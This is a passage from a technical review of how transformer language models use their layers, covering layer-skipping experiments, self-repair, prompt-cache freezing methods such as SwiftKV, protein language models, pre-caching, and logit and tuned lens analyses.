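Skipping an early layer of Llama usually removes a longer vector, relative to the residual stream, than skipping a late one. If an early layer's relative contribution is 0.3 and a late layer's is 0.1, the early skip removes three times as much in proportion to the stream. Even if all later layers were equally sensitive to any change in their input, the early skip would disturb them roughly three times as much. So the skipping experiment is not fully independent of the measurements of contribution size.

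Two results suggest that the size of a layer's contribution doesn't fully explain the effect of skipping it. Late layers in Llama 3.1 70B make relatively small contributions but change the current prediction about as much as early layers do. In Qwen 3 32B, late layers make large contributions but have only a weak effect on future predictions. A useful control would compare skipping each layer with removing a random vector of the same length as its contribution. If skipping late layers affected future predictions more than removing random vectors did, later positions would be using the late layers' contributions, though only slightly.

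Skipping a layer can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that models may behave erratically in such states because they were not trained with these interventions. They advise against replacing a component's output with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most. Skipping a layer replaces the whole layer's output with zeros. A common alternative is resample ablation, which replaces the output with the same component's output on an unrelated text.

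This problem affects the two halves differently. Strange inputs would normally make later layers behave more strangely, which should inflate the measured effects. If late layers show small effects on future tokens even under such a crude intervention, their true effects are probably small too. The large effects of early layers are less certain, because some of them may come from later layers failing on unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of a result those layers needed. Correcting for this would make the contrast between the halves smaller.

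The local version reduces the problem somewhat because it changes the input of only one layer, so the disturbance does not build up through the stack. That layer's input is still missing a piece.

### Whether other layers compensate

Skipping a layer may have little effect because other layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). At the final position, they replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later sublayer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer.

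When McGrath and colleagues disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 raised the answer's score more than before. Several later MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath's team named this the Hydra effect, and researchers generally call it self-repair.

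Self-repair could hide a late layer's effect on future tokens. For example, layer 50 might write a result at one token, and attention in layer 60 might carry it to a later token. If layer 55 writes the same result whenever layer 50 doesn't, skipping layer 50 won't affect the later token. The future-token measurements would then suggest that no later token needed the result.

Such a repair should still be visible in the version that measures all positions, because layer 55 has to add something it did not add before. If the contributions of layers 50 and 55 are equally long and layer 55 replaces all of the missing contribution, its relative change is at least 1. Csordás and colleagues find that late layers hardly affect one another, so a complete repair by a single late layer seems unlikely. If twenty layers each replaced a twentieth of the missing vector, each would change by only about 0.05,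 which would be easy to overlook. A repair could also be small if only a small part of the lost contribution was useful.

McGrath and colleagues found repairs between layers in the second half of their model, such as the one from layer 18 to layer 20. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because they measured changes in the score of one token, and a contribution can change a lot in that direction while changing little as a whole. They also describe layers as loosely coupled, since disabling one attention sublayer affects only a few of those above it. Early attention sublayers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the answer's score, while very late ones had only direct effects. That matches the all-positions result in Llama, despite the different model and method of disabling layers.

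Some self-repair requires no response from any later layer. Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads in several families of models and found that the final normalization alone makes up for a good part of the loss. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which raises what remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization factors before and after, and the head directly contributed $d$ to the correct token's score $z$, the score changes by

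$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z - \frac{S}{S'}\, d,$$

provided that no other component reacts and that the replacement output contributes nothing to the score. With $z = 15$, $d = 0.5$ and a ratio of 1.02, the loss is 0.51 and the gain 0.30. The score falls by only 0.21, less than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, which they treat as a rough indication. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had its greatest direct effect, they found that replacing its output with zeros always shortened the stream, while replacing it with the output from an unrelated text did so about 91% of the time. The same thing happens in Llama, which uses a different normalization, RMSNorm. A late layer with a relative contribution of 0.1 and a cosine of +0.15 lengthens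 the stream by 2%, so skipping it near the end of the stack gives about the ratio in the example. Measurements may therefore understate the effect of late layers on the current prediction. This would strengthen the claim that they matter for that prediction, but we could conclude little from it about future tokens.

Self-repair is also noisy. Rushing and Nanda found that its strength varies greatly from token to token for the same head, and that the repair sometimes exceeds the loss, so the model does better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot estimate a layer's true effect by adding a fixed percentage to the measured one.

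They suggest a possible reason for self-repair that favours the refinement reading. The stream may hold an estimate of the final output, with each layer reducing the remaining error. If one layer doesn't make a correction, the error stays in the stream and another layer can correct it. They support this with an experiment in which some heads' output became weaker when that same output was added to the heads' input. But they also list evidence against this as a general account. Induction heads do not seem to have backups, and some known mechanisms depend on particular heads working in sequence.

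Self-repair would seriously weaken the future-token finding if many late layers each compensated slightly when another late layer was skipped. Repair concentrated in one or two layers would weaken it less, because it should be visible in the maps that include all positions.

### What ten prompts and single skips can miss

Taking the maximum helps with tokens that are rare within a text, but not with kinds of text missing from the sample. Csordás and colleagues used ten maths problems for these maps. If later tokens need a result from some late layer in 10% of such problems, ten random problems will all miss it about 35% of the time. If they need it in 5%, the chance of missing it rises to 60%. The sample can therefore rule out frequent reuse on school maths much better than occasional reuse, and it doesn't directly test code or long documents. More prompts can only raise a maximum, so a larger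 sample might reveal some effects of late layers, but it would also raise the values for early layers.

A high maximum can be misleading because a single token can produce it. After Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic, the maximum effect of later layers on future tokens, taken over 20 examples, increased considerably, as if the model had learned to compute in more steps. But in individual examples, the increase came almost entirely from the last one or two tokens before the answer. A low maximum for late layers is therefore more informative about the sampled texts than a high one for early layers. Reporting averages or percentiles alongside the maxima would show whether early layers matter throughout a text or only at a few tokens.

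A more serious limitation is that single skips can miss redundant computation. If layers 50 and 55 write the same result in the normal run, skipping either leaves the other's copy in place. No layer has to compensate, so the maps show no change anywhere, even though later tokens may depend on the result. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own work and say that distinguishing the possibilities would require disabling several layers together.

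Small effects can also add up without duplication. Forty late layers that each change a later contribution by 0.02 would together change it by about 0.13 if the changes were perpendicular to one another, and by 0.8 if they all pointed the same way. The single-layer results are compatible with either total.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) shows how much the combination of skipped layers can matter in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K accuracy when the selection method avoided neighbouring layers, but only 40% when it could choose neighbours. Skipping layers at regular intervals or at random also greatly reduced accuracy, so spacing is not the only factor. These results suggest that adding up the effects of single skips can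 be misleading. They aren't direct evidence that late layers share reusable results, because the selected layers lay mostly in the first 40–60% of the stack and the scores don't separate current from future tokens.

Of these objections, joint effects could weaken the finding most, because late layers could matter to future tokens as a group even if each one seems dispensable when tested alone. A stronger test would withhold the outputs of many late layers from later positions at once.

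## Other tests of whether later tokens use late-layer results

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) withheld the results of many late layers at once. They changed the vectors at all earlier positions from a chosen layer upward, left the current position unchanged, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. This test covers a case that skipping one layer at a time misses, in which several late layers hold copies of the same result.

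### Freezing the earlier positions

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can read. It then uses these weights to add up transformed vectors called values. Earlier positions influence the current one only through these keys and values.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier positions at some layer $k$. If $n$ is the current position and $h_l^{(i)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$ at position $i$, the altered run has

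$$h_l^{(i)} = h_{k+1}^{(i)} \quad \text{for all } i < n \text{ and } l > k.$$

At earlier positions, the layers above $k$ still compute their own keys and values, but from the output of layer $k$. The current position passes through all the layers as usual. If the answer does not change, it did not depend on anything that the layers above $k$ normally write at earlier positions.

A harsher version replaced the vectors leaving layer $k$ with random ones of the same length. This also destroys what the lower layers wrote, so it tests whether the current position still needs any information from earlier positions.

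The researchers ran both versions on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each. The tasks were naming the capitals of 194 countries, answering 1,000 questions about short paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset, and summarizing 100 news articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so the researchers tested sums of single digits on Llemma 7B, a model with extra training on maths. They did not retrain any of the models.

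| Task | Model | Freezing does no harm from about layer | Random vectors do no harm from about layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | All three | 16 | 20–25 |
| Arithmetic | Llemma 7B | 16 | 29 |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 7B | 20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi 6B | 25 | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral 7B | 30 | never |

The arithmetic result is the most informative because it shows that late attention can matter a great deal even when no later position uses what late layers write. Llemma must attend to earlier positions until close to the top of the stack, but everything it needs from them is already there at layer 16. If Llemma adds 1 and 2 before it reaches the end of "1+2+3=", it must have the partial sum by the middle of the stack. The thresholds were similar for sums of two and three numbers, although Llemma gets about 80% of two-number sums right and only about 50% of three-number sums.

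In another test, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector at "Italy" with the vector at "France" from a different prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and "Rome" if it came later. By that depth, the necessary information about the country had already reached the position where the model predicts the answer.

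They also skipped attention from a chosen layer upward. On the three text tasks, this had about the same effect as scrambling the earlier vectors, but on arithmetic it reduced Llemma to chance level whichever layer they started from. They suggest that the model needs attention in all its layers for arithmetic because every number in a sum matters. This explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that random vectors do no harm in the top 10% of layers. Skipping attention may have done so much damage because it also removes information that heads take from the current position.

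Freezing can lower a score even when later tokens don't need the late-layer results, because it also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. If the experimenter freezes at layer 20, the key and value weights of layer 30 receive a vector from nine layers earlier than in training. Mistral's poor results on SQuAD could come from this mismatch or from a real need for late results. An unchanged score is easier to interpret, because it means that neither the mismatch nor the missing results did much harm. On the news summaries, Llama 2 did as well as normal or slightly better with the last 30% of layers frozen, while Mistral did somewhat worse than normal. The evidence that later tokens can do without late-layer results is therefore good for Llama 2 and mixed for Mistral.

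### Filling the caches of late layers from an earlier one

Companies that run language models have a commercial reason to try something similar. During prefill, a model processes the whole prompt and stores each layer's keys and values in a cache. It then generates the answer token by token, using the cache at each step. If the answer doesn't depend on late-layer results at prompt positions, the model can skip the late layers at those positions, which saves much of the computation.

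Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *SwiftKV*, did this at the data company Snowflake. Prompt tokens run through the layers up to some layer $m$, and the vector that leaves it supplies the keys and values of every layer above:

$$(K_j, V_j) = W_j^{KV} h_{m+1} \quad \text{for all } j > m.$$

In SwiftKV, the last prompt token and all generated tokens still pass through every layer. The model can therefore still use late-layer results from the answer tokens it has already generated, which makes SwiftKV a milder test than freezing.

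Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 73.7 over seven benchmarks when run normally and 73.6 when prompt tokens skipped the last quarter of the layers. Across the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models that Qiao and colleagues tested, including Llama models from 3B to 405B, skipping a quarter of the layers lowered scores by less than 0.5 points, and skipping 40–50% lowered them by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy fell quickly beyond that, and Llama 3.1 8B lost about 7 points at 62.5%. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 1.1 points at a quarter and 7.4 at half. Qiao and colleagues suggest that its streams change more between 50% and 75% of the depth. The skipping experiments also showed a weaker contrast between early and late layers in Qwen models than in Llama models.

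With a quarter of its layers skipped, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on five of the seven benchmarks and lower on the two for which it writes out its reasoning. The larger drop was on GSM8K, from 82.6 to 81.4. That is about 15 problems out of 1,319, which could be chance. But if later tokens did need late-layer results, a loss would be most likely on multi-step maths.

SwiftKV needed retraining, in which Qiao and colleagues adjusted the query, key and value weights of the affected layers, less than 10% of the model, until its outputs matched the original's. This used about 680 million tokens and took three hours on eight GPUs for the 8B model. The original Llama may therefore have relied on late-layer results at prompt positions and learned to do without them during retraining. However, keys and values are linear maps of the normalized stream, so the new weights can pick out information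 that the stream holds at layer $m$ but can't redo what the late MLPs would have computed from it. Because the queries were adjusted too, the model may also have learned to gather different information at the current position and finish the computation there. SwiftKV's accuracy is therefore evidence only that a slightly altered Llama can do without the late results. Only the experiments without retraining test whether the original needs them.

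A later method, POP, is closer to freezing. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports that POP fills the skipped layers' caches by applying their original weights to the last vector it keeps. *RidgeFill* (2026) reports that POP skips only the last third of the layers. That cutoff is close to the point where freezing stopped hurting Llama 2 on paragraphs and news articles. Another method, SPEED, fine-tunes the model to generate without prompt caches in the upper layers, so those layers cannot read the prompt.

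All of these methods except SPEED give each late layer its own keys and values, and *BellowsKV* (2026) explains why. Neighbouring layers receive similar vectors, but their weights differ, so their keys and values are dissimilar. In a trained model, making just two layers share a key noticeably worsened the predictions, even with the best possible shared key. So if a model fails when its late layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, the cause may be mismatched keys and values rather than the loss of anything the late layers computed.

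*DepthGraft* (2026) describes a design in which the top third of the layers have no cache of their own and read only the caches of the layers below. Attention therefore cannot carry the top layers' results to other positions. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one trained on the same data would measure fairly directly how much later positions benefit from late-layer results.

### Skipping a layer only while the model reads the prompt

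*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* separates prompt processing from answer generation without retraining, but for one layer at a time. The researchers skip a layer during prefill, restore it for generation, and measure how much the later layers' contributions change while the model writes its answer. They used maths problems from GSM8K and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen 3.

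Skipping a middle layer disturbed the later computation more than skipping one near either end. Csordás and colleagues also found weak effects near the top, but in Llama they found strong effects throughout the first half, including near the bottom. The disagreement might be partly because the 2026 study averages each layer's contribution over the generated tokens before comparing the two runs, so changes in opposite directions at different tokens cancel out. The study presents these results as maps without giving effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the middle and late layers differ.

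Letting the model generate freely also confounds the comparison, because the skip affects the last prompt token and so can change the first token of the answer. If it does, the two runs continue with different texts, and later contributions will differ even if no layer uses anything from the altered cache. Skipping any layer that affects the current prediction can cause this, so it should inflate the effects of late layers too. Their weak effects are therefore more convincing than the strong effects of the middle layers. Giving both runs the same answer text would remove the problem.

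### Protein models without a left-to-right order

Protein language models are transformers that read chains of amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* covers 26 of them from seven families. Two families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, predict the next amino acid, so the researchers could use the test on future tokens unchanged. The other five fill in masked positions and can attend in both directions, so no position counts as later than another.

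For these models, the researchers masked 15% of the amino acids in each protein. They then skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, covering between 20% and 80% of the masked positions and between 20% and 80% of the visible ones. The remaining masked positions took the place of future tokens. The researchers repeated this four times for each of 40 proteins and kept the largest effect. The test is less strict than the original, because some of the other positions keep the layer's output.

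Late layers generally had weak effects on other positions. In ESM2, a family of masked models, this pattern was visible at 35 million parameters, clear at 150 million and strongest at 15 billion. In the 15-billion-parameter model, many layers in the second half could each be skipped alone with little effect. The pattern also grew clearer with size in ProGen2, but not in ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token.

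These results make it unlikely that next-token prediction causes the pattern. They also help distinguish whether late layers refine the current prediction or compute results that other positions use. At a visible position, a masked model has little or nothing to predict, so refining the prediction there would be of little use. The late layers could still compute results for other positions, but skipping them at a mixture of visible and masked positions made little difference. The masked and diffusion models also had a second region of weak effects, in the earliest layers, which resembles the prompt-only results more than the Llama results.

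ESM3, which learned from protein structure and function as well as sequence, is the main exception. Skipping layers in its first half had relatively small effects on other positions. Skipping layers around the middle had the largest effects, and skipping late layers had only somewhat smaller ones. Its predictions of how mutations affect proteins also hardly improved over the first 60% of the layers.

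To find out why, the researchers gave ESM3 either the sequence or the structure of the same proteins and compared the resulting vectors. The two were very similar through the first 60% of the layers and then diverged. The researchers suggest that the early layers bring sequence and structure into a common form, which leaves the main computation to later layers. The vectors diverge at about the depth where the main computation begins, but this is a correlation in one model, and only one size of ESM3 is publicly available. DPLM2 also handles structure, but it started from a trained sequence-only model and uses the same output layer for both kinds of data. It has neither the early alignment nor the unusual profile, so training on structure doesn't by itself move the computation to later layers.

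### Computing for later tokens or for the current one

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways that computation at one position can help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes what helps the current prediction, and this turns out to help later ones too. After "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens", working out the number 12 does little to predict the next token, so it would be pre-caching. Recording that the text is about Anna may help predict both the next token and later ones, so it could be a breadcrumb.

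Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as used at position $i$. The full gradient is

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models using only the terms with $j = i$. Such a model can still read earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward a position for helping later ones. The difference in loss between a myopic and a normal model measures how much pre-caching helps.

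On an artificial task built to require pre-caching, a two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training. Always predicting zero would give a loss of 1.26. So transformers learn to compute for later positions when the task requires it.

On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so reading them lowered the normal model's loss by 2.05, and myopic training lost about 6% of that improvement. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that took its earlier vectors from the normal model and was trained only to improve the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so helping later predictions makes the normal model's current prediction only very slightly worse.

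Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family, tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference grew from the 70-million-parameter model upward, and the paper calls it non-negligible in the largest model. These models started from normally trained versions and were then trained further on 10 million passages of 64 tokens. Part of the growth could be because larger models need more training to adjust to the myopic scheme. The passages are also too short to show planning over a paragraph or more.

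The experiment doesn't separate early layers from late ones, so the additional pre-caching in larger models could take place mostly in the first half of the layers, even if the late layers are weak. During the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the part of the gradient from the current prediction was always larger than the part from later predictions. The part from later predictions is zero for the top layer's output, because later positions cannot read it.

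More recent work suggests that the task matters as well as the size of the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's internal vectors into short codes and measured how much these revealed about the tokens the model then produced. On text from an artificial grammar, the codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens. On a path-finding task, they were informative about tokens much further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next token. The codes summarize all layers below the last one together, so the plans could be in either the earlier or the later half of the layers.

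## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Skipping or freezing layers shows which later computations depend on them, but not how the prediction develops from layer to layer. The logit lens makes this development visible by treating the stream that enters layer $l$ as if it were the final one:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)).$$

Here Norm is the model's final normalization and $W$ is its output matrix. The lens shows what the model would predict if layer $l$ and all the layers above it added nothing at that position. In GPT-2, the lens predictions mostly move gradually toward the final one, and a sensible guess often appears by the middle layers. For instance, in a passage about GPT-3, the intermediate layers predicted "million" after "175", and the last layers changed this to a comma.

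### Mismatched encodings

The lens can show a prediction only if the layer stores it in the directions that the output matrix uses. Suppose the score for "Paris" is the first number in the stream. If layer 30 records Paris in the second number and layer 60 copies it to the first, the lens shows Paris only after layer 60, although the stream has contained it since layer 30.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found that the logit lens works badly on several models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and in most layers its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the average predictions of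 two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give several reasons why the logit lens can be inaccurate at intermediate layers. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values in some layers but not in others, and the statistics of the remaining coordinates also change gradually with depth. Later layers may also add roughly the same vector for every text, and the lens omits that vector.

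Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a trained matrix $A_l$ and a trained vector $b_l$ in front of the logit lens:

$$q_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens prediction, while the model stays fixed. Each layer has its own map, trained on about 66 million tokens. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in all the models tested.

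In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned map raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from about 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. It also made the first sign of the mechanism under study visible six layers earlier.

### What a trained map can add

The tuned lens has the opposite weakness, because its map may supply information that the model has not yet computed at that layer. Suppose a model must name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and by layer 30 it has computed only "Texas". If "Texas" in the residual stream often precedes "Austin" in the output, the map can learn to turn "Texas" into "Austin". The lens then shows "Austin" at layer 30, before the model has computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this problem on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer.

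Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They trained the maps to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward a map for predicting better than the full model. But a map at layer 30 can still supply something that the model computes only at layer 50. They also removed the directions in the stream that the lens relied on most, and found that this tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This is good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already computed the same prediction from them at that layer.

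*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that the two lenses can place an answer at different layers. The researchers intervened on Gemma 2 2B's stream to steer the model toward particular answers, and searched all 26 layers for the one where this worked best. In four of five groups of tasks, the layer where the logit lens read answers most accurately was the best one or close to it. For the tuned lens, this was true only of geography. On analogies, the tuned lens was most accurate at layer 21 instead of 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of its best effect. The comparison favours the logit lens, which measures what this kind of steering uses, but it still shows that an answer may be readable before it is in a form that affects the output.

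Both lenses miss some intermediate results. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), they give a low score to an attention head whose output points toward the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

### Where predictions start to converge in Llama

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the final one, and the overlap between their five most probable tokens. The divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise near the point where skipping a layer stops having much effect on future tokens. Layer contributions also shrink there, and their cosine similarity with the residual stream changes sign. They take this agreement as confirmation that the second half of the network refines the current prediction. They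 plotted the same curves for Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned 70B model and three Qwen 3 models, but do not discuss how closely the turning points agree in those models.

Some convergence is unavoidable in a network that works by addition, because the stream comes to share more and more terms with the final one. The baseline of equal, perpendicular contributions shows how much to expect. Suppose each of 80 layers also moves the stream equally far toward the correct token, and that 100,000 other tokens all have the same lower score. After normalization, the gap between the correct token's score and the others' is $\sqrt{l/80}$ times the final gap. With a final gap of 15, the lens would show the following:

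| Layers completed | Probability of the correct token | KL divergence to the final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0 |

In this baseline, most of the rise in probability happens in the second half, even though every layer contributes equally. A late jump in the probability of the answer is therefore weak evidence that late layers do something special. But the KL divergence falls from the start in the baseline, so accumulation alone doesn't explain why it begins to fall only near the middle in Llama.

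A change in encoding could explain that. If Llama forms its predictions earlier and only starts moving them into the output directions around the middle, the logit lens would show the same curve. Trained maps often reveal answers at earlier layers than the logit lens does, so a tuned lens might well put Llama's turning point earlier, away from the layer where effects on future tokens fade. Csordás and colleagues used only the logit lens here. The agreement between the two layers supports their reading, but it is weaker evidence than the skipping experiments, which don't depend on how a layer encodes its predictions.

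Even a genuine late change in the prediction could be either light refinement or the computation of the answer. Llemma, the maths model in the freezing experiments, had to attend to earlier positions until close to its last layer when it added numbers. If a model collects the numbers and adds them in late layers, the divergence between its intermediate and final predictions also falls late.

A newer method gives a different picture of the upper layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the stream at one layer changes the final stream at the same position and at later ones. For each layer, it averages these effects over many positions and a thousand prompts:

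$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_l^{(t)}}\right].$$

Multiplying the stream by $J_l$ and then applying the logit lens gives a ranked list of tokens that the layer's contents tend to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It output only the count, but the lists from the middle layers also included words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". The predicted next token dominated the lists only in the final few layers.

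If this is typical, the layers used only to predict the next token may make up much less than half of the stack in some models. But Sonnet 4.5 is a different model from Llama, and the lens describes average tendencies, so a word that appears in it may have no effect on later tokens in a particular text.

### Early guesses and how often they change

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used tuned lenses to follow predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded each layer's top guess for the next token, and grouped the guesses by token frequency.

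The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. After the first layer of Pythia, they accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. The other models showed a similar trend. Later layers replaced about 80% of these common guesses and almost all first-layer guesses outside the hundred most common tokens. The paper puts the share of all early guesses that were replaced at more than 80% in one place and 60–80% in another.

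Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that a common token is the model's best guess when little context is available, and that later layers replace this guess as attention gathers more of the text and the MLPs retrieve facts.

But the guess may come from the lens rather than the layer. If a layer held no information about the next token, the map that minimizes the KL divergence would always output the average of the model's final predictions. Its top guess would be the token that is most probable on average, probably "the" or a punctuation mark. The logit lens, which has no trained map, shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode those layers.

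They ran two checks for bias in the tuned lens. In the first, the lens gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer did. That rules out a general excess of common tokens, but a lens that always output the final layer's average prediction would also pass. In the second, they retrained the lens on Pythia with the influence of "the" on the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This is better evidence that the signal comes from the residual stream, but it may not be conclusive, because the lens is trained to match a whole probability distribution. If they reduced the weight only of positions where "the" comes next, the lens could still learn to predict "the" from the many other positions where the model gives it some probability.

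The first layer seems to hold some useful information. About 20% of its common guesses are still the top prediction at the final layer, and always guessing "the", which makes up 4–5% of the text, would probably succeed less often. The top token keeps changing from layer to layer, although less often in later layers, and this is more relevant to the role of late layers than whether the model or the lens makes the first guess.

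### Choosing between answer options

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt included four solved examples. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, then competed with one another in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia leaned toward A in its middle layers, and on the sentiment task it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

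To check this without a lens, they took the vector at the answer position while the model processed a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. After an insertion at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. After an insertion beyond a certain depth, it answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

The lens predicted this transition well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where the valid options took much longer to fill the top ranks. The word "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top on the sentiment task, and one of the MMLU letters sometimes appeared in lower case.

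The insertion test shows when the model has settled on a type of answer, but it doesn't show when the model chooses between A and B. Swapping vectors between two MMLU questions with different correct letters would test that directly. The model might also first represent its choice in another form, such as a position in the list, and convert it into a letter later. A lens that tracks the rank of letters would miss the earlier choice.

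If the choice does happen late, it does much more than refine the prediction. A model that gives four options equal probability would get 25% of the questions right, so any accuracy above that depends on the choice. Csordás's two measures can easily miss this. If all four letters are already among the top five tokens and stay there, the overlap with the final prediction is at least 80% before the model has chosen. The KL divergence can also be smaller for the choice than for sharpening that leaves the answer unchanged. It is 0.45 when the probabilities move from 0.25 for each letter to 0.7 for one and 0.1 for each of the others, but 0.56 when a letter that already leads rises from 0.5 to 0.97 and the others share the rest equally.

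Once the model has written "B", it can compute later tokens from the letter itself, without using the late-layer vectors that produced it. Late layers can therefore decide the answer and still have weak effects on future tokens. Csordás and colleagues found little sign of late layers building on one another at the same position, but they tested maths word problems, not multiple-choice questions.

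### Facts of several tokens and parts of speech

Some answers, such as "New York City" for the location of the Statue of Liberty, take more than one token. Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which each answer token reached the top rank, using factual questions that the models answered correctly. In Pythia, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Single-token answers reached it at around layer 15.

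If the third token of a name is already the top prediction at layer 12, that prediction cannot depend on anything layer 27 wrote when the model produced the first token, except through the choice of that token. In that case, the model gets the rest of the name from the preceding text and from results in its lower layers. Gupta and colleagues also examined wrong answers, where the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer. Later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first.

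In ordinary text, function words and punctuation reached the top rank much earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In both Pythia and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" and "a" reached it at around layer 5 on average, and the content words closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. But function words are also more frequent, so the comparison doesn't separate difficulty from frequency. If the lens ranks "the" first almost everywhere in the early layers, "the" will reach the top rank early whenever it is the final prediction. Requiring the token to stay on top for the remaining layers gave similar results, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a default that matches the final prediction can stay on top throughout. Comparing function words and content words of equal frequency would be a fairer test.

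Another tuned-lens study, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), found only a weak link between difficulty and depth. It tested whether five models settle on wrong answers later than on right ones. Of the correlations it measured, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3.

### Late neurons that adjust confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of MLP neurons that refine predictions in the last layer of several models by changing how confident those predictions are. An MLP neuron is a single unit that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the unit is.

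Entropy neurons write long vectors in directions to which the output matrix gives almost no weight. They therefore have little direct effect on any token's score, but they lengthen the stream, and the final normalization then shrinks everything else. If the stream is $x$ and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector $n$ of this kind, every difference between two scores is multiplied by

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + \|n\|^2}}.$$

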